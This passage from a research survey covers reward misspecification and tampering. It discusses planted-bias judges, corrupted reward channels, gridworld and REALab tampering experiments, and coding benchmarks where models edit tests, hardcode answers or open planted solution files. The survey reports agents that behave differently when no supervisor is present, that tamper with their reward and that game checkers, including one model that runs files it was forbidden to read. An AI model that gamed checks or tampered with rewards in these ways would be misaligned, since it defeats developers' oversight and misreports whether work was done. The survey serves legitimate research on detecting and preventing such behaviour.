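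### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The obvious use for a planted bias is to test a remedy, and most remedies target one feature at a time. Lamparth and colleagues tested one on a reward model whose biases nobody had planted. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

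new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The last row of the table shows the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
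| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have considered the penalty a success.

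Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers highly. The rise in confidence fits this account, but accuracy may have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Measured sycophancy did not change significantly, even though short answers and endorsement were correlated in the Reddit data, so a correlation between two features does not guarantee that pressure will move from one to the other.

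### Why a fixed audit set cannot show the difference

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of stored responses. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) includes a typical example called PreferenceHack, which doesn't involve training a policy on the reward. A language model makes wrong answers longer, turns them into lists or gives them a positive tone, and the reward model passes if it still scores the correct answer higher.

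Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can fail completely. They construct cases in which every possible score on the audit set is the same whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected it. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof changes only the starting policy. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. What the trained policy writes therefore depends on which features already went together in the starting policy's responses. If the features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, there is a simple formula. Removing a reward of g per unit of length changes the average of any feature by

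−g × (covariance of that feature with length) / β.

Suppose g and β are both 1, the true reward is quality, and the reward model also rewards length and confidence. The table shows four starting policies with invented covariances.

| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
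| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Success, but confidence rises |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer answers are better and less confident, so removing the reward for length makes its answers shorter, worse and more confident. An audit set of responses from another source has the same features, scores and true rewards in all four rows, because none of these depends on the policy in training. Even perfect knowledge of that set therefore does not show which responses the new policy will write more often.

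The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues found a milder version in practice when they re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

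The same paper proves that a different test is sufficient. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compares their outputs for true reward and for every other feature that might earn undeserved reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting these biases, and none reported all this evidence. Liu and colleagues reported some of it for *BIASREDUCER*, a method for editing several biases out of a reward model. They trained policies on the edited rewards and found less padding and sycophancy at similar quality, but they did not report how confident the answers were, and another language model judged the quality.

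### Testbeds with a single planted bias

CHERRL avoids the problem with audit sets because it scores the trained policy's own outputs, but it measures only one feature. Suppose a developer uses it to test a remedy for self-praise, and the policy stops praising itself but starts to exploit a bias the clean judge already had. The planted gap would close and the clean score would rise, so the testbed would record a success even if the answers had become worse.

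An experimenter could check for this by planting two biases whose features tend to appear together, correcting one and watching the other. The CHERRL formula can include several bonuses, but Wang and colleagues used only one in each run. Those runs are an easier test of a remedy than an ordinary judge would be, because an ordinary judge has other biases that the policy can exploit once the first stops raising the reward.

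### What kind of error a planted bias is

The planted error is mainly causal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw in ordinary reward models as a direct path from an irrelevant feature to the predicted reward, so changing the feature alone changes the reward but not the quality. CHERRL adds one such path of known strength. Early in training, a warm closing phrase may accompany a good answer because both come from the same helpful style. The policy then learns to add the phrase regardless of the answer's quality, so the phrase no longer indicates quality.

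The error can also look extremal, because the proxy seems accurate until the feature becomes common. Suppose clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the feature is unrelated to quality. With a bonus of 0.5, the correlation between proxy and clean score is 0.94 when 2% of outputs have the feature and 0.62 when half do. The correlation returns to 1 when all outputs have it, because giving every output the same bonus doesn't change their rankings. Only the policy's behaviour changes across these cases, not the formula for the error. The causal label is more useful because it points to the remedy, which is to stop the feature from affecting the reward.

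Regressional Goodhart describes this error poorly because the bonus is not noise that averaging could reduce. The error is adversarial only in the broad sense, since nothing in the CHERRL runs suggests that Qwen3-4B had a goal of its own.

### Control at the cost of realism

Adding a fixed bonus α makes the bias easy to measure but also limits the harm. The policy with the highest proxy reward has a clean score at most α below the best achievable, just as the size of the error in a handwritten proxy's weights caps the loss. A single sentence of self-praise may be enough to collect the bonus, and the policy can then gain more only by writing better answers. A natural bias towards length has no such limit, because each extra paragraph may earn more.

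CHERRL also adds a fixed bonus only when the second judge detects the feature. A natural reward model may score a slightly more confident answer slightly higher, which lets a policy move towards the bias in small steps. CHERRL does not reward those small steps, so some biases may be harder to find than in ordinary training. And the bonus is the same for good and bad answers, whereas self-praise may sway a real judge mainly when the judge cannot check the answer.

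The clean score is less certain than the bonus. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased only in the sense that it has no bonus added, and it still comes from a language model judge with its own biases. If that judge already adds 0.1 to answers that praise themselves, the clean score understates the harm from the planted bias by 0.1 for each such answer. Two of the researchers checked the judge by scoring responses from 24 training steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This is reasonably close for single scores, but an average difference does not show whether the judge's errors grow as the feature becomes more common. The check also could not catch anything the shared rubrics leave out, and such omissions were the main problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with a strong judge.

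The length-penalty experiment has the opposite strengths. Developers can download and use its reward model, and the model's biases came from ordinary training. But the true reward is only partly known, because accuracy on trivia questions measures only a narrow part of answer quality. The researchers also had to guess which features the pressure might shift towards. They measured confidence and sycophancy, and could have missed a shift towards anything else.

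## Reward signals the agent can corrupt

A policy trained against a judge with a planted bias can collect the judge's bonus, but it can't change the bonus or alter the score before it reaches the learner. Outside such testbeds, the reward channel that carries the score to the learner may include sensors, files, code and people, and the agent may be able to interfere with some of them. Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing this channel instead of the outcome the reward should measure.

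### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one element to the standard theory of reinforcement learning. In a state s with true reward R(s), the agent observes

observed reward = C(s, R(s)),

where C is a corruption function. In a sound state, C returns R(s) unchanged. The agent doesn't choose C, but its actions decide which states it visits, so it can seek out states where C inflates the reward. As with a wrong weight in a handwritten proxy, repeating the measurement does not average out the error.

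One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Suppose there are two possible houses, each with five rooms where the robot can stay (the numbers are invented).

| Room | Observed reward | True reward in house 1 | True reward in house 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bedroom | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
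| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In house 1, only the shower gives a corrupt reward reading. A robot that maximises observed reward stays there and earns no true reward, when it could earn 0.9 per step in the kitchen. In house 2, only the shower gives a correct reading. The robot observes the same rewards in both houses, so it can't tell them apart. It forgoes 0.9 per step if it stays in the shower in house 1 or in the kitchen in house 2. Tossing a coin between the two rooms makes the average loss 0.45 per step in either house, and no policy can do better in both.

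Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. They measure a policy by its regret, or how much less true reward it earns than a policy that knows the environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. As in the table, the proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, so that the two true rewards add up to 1 in every room.

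### When richer data helps

The impossibility result no longer holds if the designer can limit the corruption. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. If q is 1, the robot can rule out house 2, where four rooms are corrupt, but it still can't tell whether the false reading is in the shower, in the kitchen or nowhere. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still suffer nearly the worst possible regret, even if q is limited, high rewards are common and the agent can move freely.

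It helps if the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another, which is called decoupled reinforcement learning. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. An agent that can always get from any state to any other can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. When q is 1, reports from three states are enough. If the robot hears in the hall and the kitchen that the shower is worth 0, but hears in the shower that it is worth 1, the majority is right.

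This works because the corruption depends on where the robot is when it receives the report. If the person is wrong about showers, the robot receives the same wrong report in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that such systematic errors probably need different assumptions.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) puts language models in this setting, gives them the richer data as a single verified record, and asks them to diagnose the corruption. The models recognised a corrupted channel more easily than they confirmed that a sound one was sound. The experiment also reproduced an earlier finding that models state the correct reasoning but still choose greedily. Information that is sufficient in theory may therefore not change what a model does.

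### When randomness helps

If the agent can't cross-check rewards, it can avoid relying on the single highest one. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot in house 1 is equally likely to choose the bedroom, kitchen or shower, and its average true reward is about 0.57.

If the agent can stay wherever it likes and high true rewards are common (at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, and similarly at other levels), a suitable threshold guarantees that

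regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

where n is the number of states. With one corrupt state in a thousand the limit is 0.06, but with one in five it is 0.69, which guarantees little. Choosing random actions is no substitute, because many different actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. They compared Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, with a quantilising agent at three thresholds.

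| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilising | Even choice among goal and corrupt tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising did about as well as a uniform random choice would when there were two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile, it did worse than random choice would at every threshold, and its results varied widely between runs.

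### Three kinds of corruption

The word "corruption" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

| Situation | Example in the house | What could still give a correct score |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor is wrong in some states | The reading is always 1 in the shower | A report from another room |
| The agent changes the sensor | The robot covers its camera | A second camera |
| The agent changes the reward code or the person giving feedback | The robot edits the scoring program, or talks the owner into liking a dirty house | A protected copy of the program, or judgements recorded earlier |

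The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) divides reward tampering into rewriting the reward code, influencing the users who train a reward model, and manipulating the reward function's inputs. A sensor that gives a robot the wrong reward in the shower fits none of these categories, because the robot only has to go there to receive it.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, make a related distinction between accurate feedback, which expresses what the designer wants, and secure feedback, which reaches the agent unaltered. Inaccurate feedback leads to what they call reward gaming, and insecure feedback leads to tampering. They point out that changing the function that computes the feedback is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same numbers. The observed rewards may therefore not show whether the designer needs to replace a sensor or repair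 edited code.

Everitt and colleagues' model can represent tampering if the state includes the condition of the sensor, but their guarantees may then fail. Suppose house 1 has a switch that permanently fixes the reading at 1. The five rooms, each with the switch on or off, now give ten states. Six are corrupt (all five with the switch on, and the shower with it off), so a majority vote would need more than twelve observers. Once the robot flips the switch, it also can't return to the lab with the switch off, so a safe state no longer helps. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that the agent can influence as an open question.

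### Boats, tomatoes and an absent supervisor

Three of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built contain different errors, though they are often grouped together as reward hacking. As in the box-pushing grid, the agent never observes the true reward. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid.

In the boat race, an agent should sail clockwise around a track of eight cells, four of which have arrows. It gets 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. The true reward is clockwise progress minus anticlockwise progress. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Moving back and forth across one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, the same rate. Both algorithms learned to go back and forth, perhaps because that takes less exploration to discover than a whole lap. This error belongs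 with the handwritten proxies, because the agent can't tamper with anything. The formula correctly counts arrow crossings, and the mistake was to reward them.

In the tomato garden, the agent should water plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The visible reward is the number of plants that look watered, and the true reward is the number that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering. The bucket is meant to represent the agent changing its sensor, but in the program the agent only steps onto a cell where the observation is wrong, and the effect ends when it leaves.

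In the third grid, a supervisor is present in half the episodes. The reward the agent receives subtracts 30 points for taking a shortcut only if the supervisor is there, but the true reward always subtracts them. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. The agent could observe whether the supervisor was there, so it did not have to distract or mislead anyone.

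*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) rewrites several of these grids as text games for language models and deliberately leaves words about safety out of the descriptions. In its boat race, the prompt includes the scoring rule and an instruction to maximise reward over 20 steps. A language model can work out the loophole from the rules, whereas A2C and Rainbow had to find it by trial and error.

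### Rocks and Diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a grid where the agent can change the reward function itself. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

reward = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

The true reward uses the designer's intended values, a = 1 and b = −1. But both values are stored in the grid, where the agent can change them. The program also starts with a mistake that rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it when the agent walks past. The agent can therefore tamper with the reward parameters by visiting the tile that holds them, or keep the faulty reward by avoiding the user.

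Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks, and the user has already corrected the parameters. An agent that pushes in only the diamond earns 1 per step. If it changes b to 1 and pushes in everything, it earns 4 per step, but the true reward is 1 − 3 = −2. The 2019 paper contains an analysis of what an optimal agent would do, but no training experiment.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has since trained agents on Rocks and Diamonds, tomato watering and the absent-supervisor grid. Its method predicts the effect of learning from a stored experience before deciding whether to use that experience. Unlike penalties for moving away from a base policy, it doesn't require a policy that the designer already trusts.

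### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues designed REALab, a three-dimensional simulator, so that tampering would come from the environment's ordinary physics instead of a special rule. The reward reaches the agent only through physical objects, usually a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis is the reward. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. The simulator calculates the true reward from its internal state and uses it only for evaluation.

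How long the corruption lasts depends on which block the agent moves. Suppose the base block is at position 2 and the program delivers a reward of 1 by placing the other block at position 3. If the agent moves that second block to 6, it reads a reward of 4, but the program puts the block back at the next step. If the agent moves the base block to 0 instead, the program keeps placing the second block relative to the old base position, so every later reward is 2 points too high.

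In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

Kumar and colleagues had to help the agent find this strategy. The agent could collect apples without knowing the blocks existed, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, it didn't explore enough to discover them, so the researchers adjusted the distance. They expect tampering to be easier to discover in some real tasks, because an assistant that learns to predict and talk to its user is already learning what it would need to influence that user's feedback.

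### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy for tampering. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its later consequences, and the agent maximises this approval score one step at a time. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

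Suppose approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next feedback the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and it tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to work.

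The proof assumes that tampering shifts the answers to all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise the feedback only for questions about itself. For example, an assistant could persuade its user that persuasion is good. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the policy tampers half the time, those answers average 5 while answers about working average 1, and the protection fails. If it tampers only 5% of the time, tampering averages 0.5 and working still scores higher. Decoupling may therefore stop rare tampering from becoming common but fail to remove tampering that is already common.

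| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

An episode counted as tampering if the delivered and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The agent in the last row had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Switching to approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. Those agents tampered only when they met a block on the way to an apple, since they had no incentive to seek one out. Uesato and colleagues warn that this depends on the task. They also tried penalising tampering with a learned detector, but the agent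 found ways around it.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true reward. Its approval was therefore accurate by design, and the experiments did not test human supervisors who misjudge an action's consequences.

### Agents that set their own reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reduces tampering to a single step. A language model does a task and grades its own answer. In one condition that grade is the reward, and in a comparison condition the reward is the model's actual accuracy. When the grade set the reward, it rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed low. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 in sentiment classification and 0.92 in summarisation, where accuracy was at most about 0.08 because the grade can't exceed 1. Because the model graded itself in both conditions, the comparison shows that control over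 the reward caused much of the inflation.

Tampering can also disrupt learning without becoming a habit. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave grid agents a button that let them tamper with an intrinsic reward, an extra reward meant to help them learn. Agents solved the task in all 20 training runs without the button, but in only 4 with it. The agents with the button met the study's criterion for wireheading, a common name for an agent taking control of its own reward, but the researchers call that criterion weak. Late in training, these agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, fewer than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The button clearly disrupted learning, but the count of presses does not show that the final policies were exploiting it.

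### Causal, but rarely adversarial in the strict sense

When an agent changes a sensor, the reward code or a person's judgement, this is metric manipulation, which is a type of causal failure. Krakovna and Kumar also classify tampering this way. The last row of Uesato and colleagues' results amounts to a direct test of the effect of tampering. On the same task, the true reward rose from 1.0 to 14.8 when the agent could no longer affect its reward.

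When a sensor is wrong in some states, the error is better described as extremal, because the agent moves to where the reading no longer tracks the goal. The tomato grid could be classed as extremal or causal, depending on whether the bucket is treated as a place with a bad reading or as something the agent does to its sensor.

All of these failures are adversarial in the broad sense, but none is clearly so in the strict sense. The agents in the grids and REALab had an incentive to raise the observed reward, which explains their behaviour without assuming any further goal. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the channel working.

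*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a process in which a model's outputs influence human feedback so that training reinforces a bias, such as promoting a brand, rather than merely earning the model more reward. The paper argues that this can happen without the model being aware of training, even though the model seems to be pursuing a separate goal. The biased outputs may also be the better ones, and raters may prefer them for that reason.

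These environments still let the policy alter the evaluator, which gold-model and planted-bias experiments don't. But they make tampering unusually simple. The bucket is a few moves away, and the researchers placed REALab's blocks where agents would find them. Nobody inspects the garden or notices that the blocks have moved, so the agents never have to hide the tampering. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can avoid correction just by walking around the user.

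## Coding and game environments with a planted loophole

Language models that write code usually get their reward from a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs. In the newest family of testbeds, the experimenter leaves a way to pass the checker without doing the task, but can still verify exactly what the model did. Some of these experiments train a model on the flawed reward. Others only run a model that is already trained, so they measure its existing behavior and not what it would learn from that reward.

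### A test suite checks only the cases it contains

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests check only 2019, 2020 and 2024. A function that accepts every year divisible by four passes, so the proxy reward is 1. But it also accepts 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years because a century year must be divisible by 400. The function is wrong about only three years in every 400, but the task required a correct function, so the true reward is 0.

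In a scope error, the check covers only part of the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case. The program-repair system GenProg had to sort a list, but the checker tested only whether the output was in order, and GenProg returned an empty list.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built around this kind of error. The visible tests test each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires the combinations, so a program that meets it passes both sets of tests.

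All the models tested scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents search through more candidate programs did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

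Zhao and colleagues count any gap between proxy and true reward as reward hacking, but a gap does not show that the agents were aiming at the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would also happen if they wrote more bugs. Khalifa and colleagues call a program that fails hidden tests a hack only if there is further evidence, such as values copied from the visible tests.

Hidden tests also check only some cases, so they can miss the same errors as the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests for each of 154 programming problems. Three times, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general. Comparing the two suites doesn't reveal an error they share, just as comparing a proxy reward model with a gold one doesn't reveal an error common to both.

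### Countdown-Code

Arithmetic puzzles avoid this difficulty because a short program can check an answer completely. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues ask the model to reach a target number using each of the given numbers exactly once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model can rewrite both the file that states the puzzle, which has a blank for the answer, and the file that contains the test.

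proxy reward = 1 if the test, as the model leaves it, reports success, and 0 otherwise

true reward = 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, and 0 otherwise

A hack is any response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The model can hack by changing the test or by changing the puzzle into one it can solve. Neither edit affects the true reward, which depends only on the original puzzle.

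The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train eight open-weight models on the proxy, with a small extra reward for formatting. Only two learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles, although the loophole was open throughout. As with the blocks in REALab, training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy comes across it.

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. Filtering by the test, which was the proxy, could not remove these examples because they had passed it.

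Models fine-tuned on this data hardly ever cheated at first, but reinforcement learning then made some of them cheat more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack without the examples, reached a hacking rate of 96% with them. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, its rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, so the examples caused the hacking. Llama-3.1-8B never took up the exploit, and Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20%.

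The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. A second experiment used 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B now ended up hacking about 80% of the time in all three conditions, although the 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data.

The examples may also have taught a particular way to hack. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle and left the test file untouched. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

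Two prompts that prohibited editing the tests suppressed hacking during training, but the stricter one also drove the true reward to zero. Penalising detected hacks worked better, because the true reward recovered and kept improving. Every hack in this environment involves editing a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it.

### Does hacking spread to other tasks?

An earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), studied whether models that learn simpler specification gaming go on to tamper with their reward, according to the summary in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). The same source describes School of Reward Hacks, a later dataset whose creators found that fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking can induce other misaligned behaviour. Most of that dataset's demonstrations were hacks its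 creators chose on purpose, whereas the hacks in Countdown-Code's training data were few and accidental.

Khalifa and colleagues tested for a similar spread by giving their trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible per problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hacking rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before the researchers' additional training to 38% at the end of it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. The models hacked by copying expected values from the visible tests, instead of editing files as they had before. The researchers conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the proxy rather than a single technique.

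That reading is plausible, but the measurement is weaker than in the puzzles because a language model labeled which solutions were hacks. Its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

### Planting loopholes and logging their use

Countdown-Code detects hacks by checking the answer, while *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) detects use of the loophole itself. It gives the model a simulated filesystem alongside each of 21 text games. Software between the model and the game inspects every action, and a function h(observation, action) returns 1 if the action uses a planted loophole and 0 otherwise. Detecting hacks this way requires no human reviewer or judge.

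The researchers ran 12 models in runs of three consecutive games, and counted a run as hacked if h returned 1 at any point.

| Planted loophole | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code, which the model can read | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
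| A file whose contents reach the opponent | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

A model's exploitation rate for one loophole is a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for bugs and the highest for the file that reaches the opponent. Averaged over the four loopholes, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Models generally hacked more when the game was harder and less when the loophole was harder to find. In the word game Wordle, two models always read the solution when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. In runs of ten games, a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again.

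In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic coding and command-line tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and monitoring software logged every access to those files. Each model attempted every task once under each of five instructions.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read this folder |
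|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues regard the second column of rates as the most realistic, since a designer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't describe a flaw that nobody knows about. In that column, even the four models that responded well to warnings opened the files in 12 to 25% of runs. Gemini's rate was higher with a general warning than with none, but this could be chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs. In one run under the last instruction, GLM-5.2 ran the forbidden files and reasoned that the instruction only prohibited reading them.

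### What the flags count

Each flag in the Terminal Bench suite marks a real access to a planted file. But if a model passes the tests by a route that nobody planted, the software records no hack. Roth and colleagues therefore call their method "sound but not complete" and treat every measured rate as a lower bound on the true rate of reward hacking.

Other routes probably exist. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that other researchers had Claude Opus 5 attack the checkers in Terminal-Bench. Its success rate was 69.9% before they repaired the checkers and 12.1% afterwards. This shows that a model can find such routes when told to look for them, but not that it takes them unprompted.

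The lower bound also depends on counting every access as a hack. In the earlier study of text games, Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. The prompts for those games mention the filesystem but do not say that any of it is off limits. In the Terminal Bench suite, the folder contains a note meant to discourage exploration, but it only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

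Suppose 30% of runs are flagged, a sixth of those accesses are innocent, and another 3% of runs exploit a loophole that nobody planted. The real rate is then 25% + 3% = 28%, below the measured 30%. The objection that some accesses are innocent mostly disappears when the instruction explicitly forbids access to the files. For the games, the researchers reply that models often described their own actions as cheating and repeated them, which is hard to explain as curiosity.

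### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) alter the tests so that they contradict the written specification, and tell the model to follow the specification. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the true reward of every pass is zero. The checker is wrong about a case it contains, rather than too narrow.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. On another version of the short problems, its pass rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests.

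Gabor and colleagues object that many of these passes involve correcting a faulty test, which a developer might welcome. Most problems in their own benchmark have an honest solution. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, wrote expected answers into its program on only one of 145 such problems, but on four of the nine whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers.

Results from these benchmarks do not combine into a single measure of a model's tendency to hack. Roth and colleagues tested four newer models, which cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the Terminal Bench suite and least often on ImpossibleBench.

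### Narrow checkers and editable checkers

A model can pass a test suite without doing the task if the suite covers too few cases or if the model can change the suite. *SimHack* (2026) puts each of these errors into a separate environment built on the same programming problems. In both, a program earns full reward by passing either a thorough set of tests or a weaker check. In the first environment, the weaker check runs only the examples printed in the problem. In the second, it is a test function that the model may write itself.

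Changing the test is metric manipulation, and therefore a causal failure. Copying the expected answers into the program is also a causal failure, even though the test stays the same. Passing three tests is decent evidence that an honestly written program works, but copying the answers breaks the link between passing and working. If training merely favours honest attempts that happen to pass despite a bug, the failure is one of selection, because nothing has interfered with the measure.

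Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from tailoring programs to them. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered honest performance.

All these exploits are adversarial in the broad sense, more clearly than those in the gridworlds, because a capable model can read the checker's code, notice the flaw and plan how to exploit it. But as in the gridworlds, the incentive to score well is enough to explain the exploits, so they need not be adversarial in the strict sense.

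### Flaws that nobody planted

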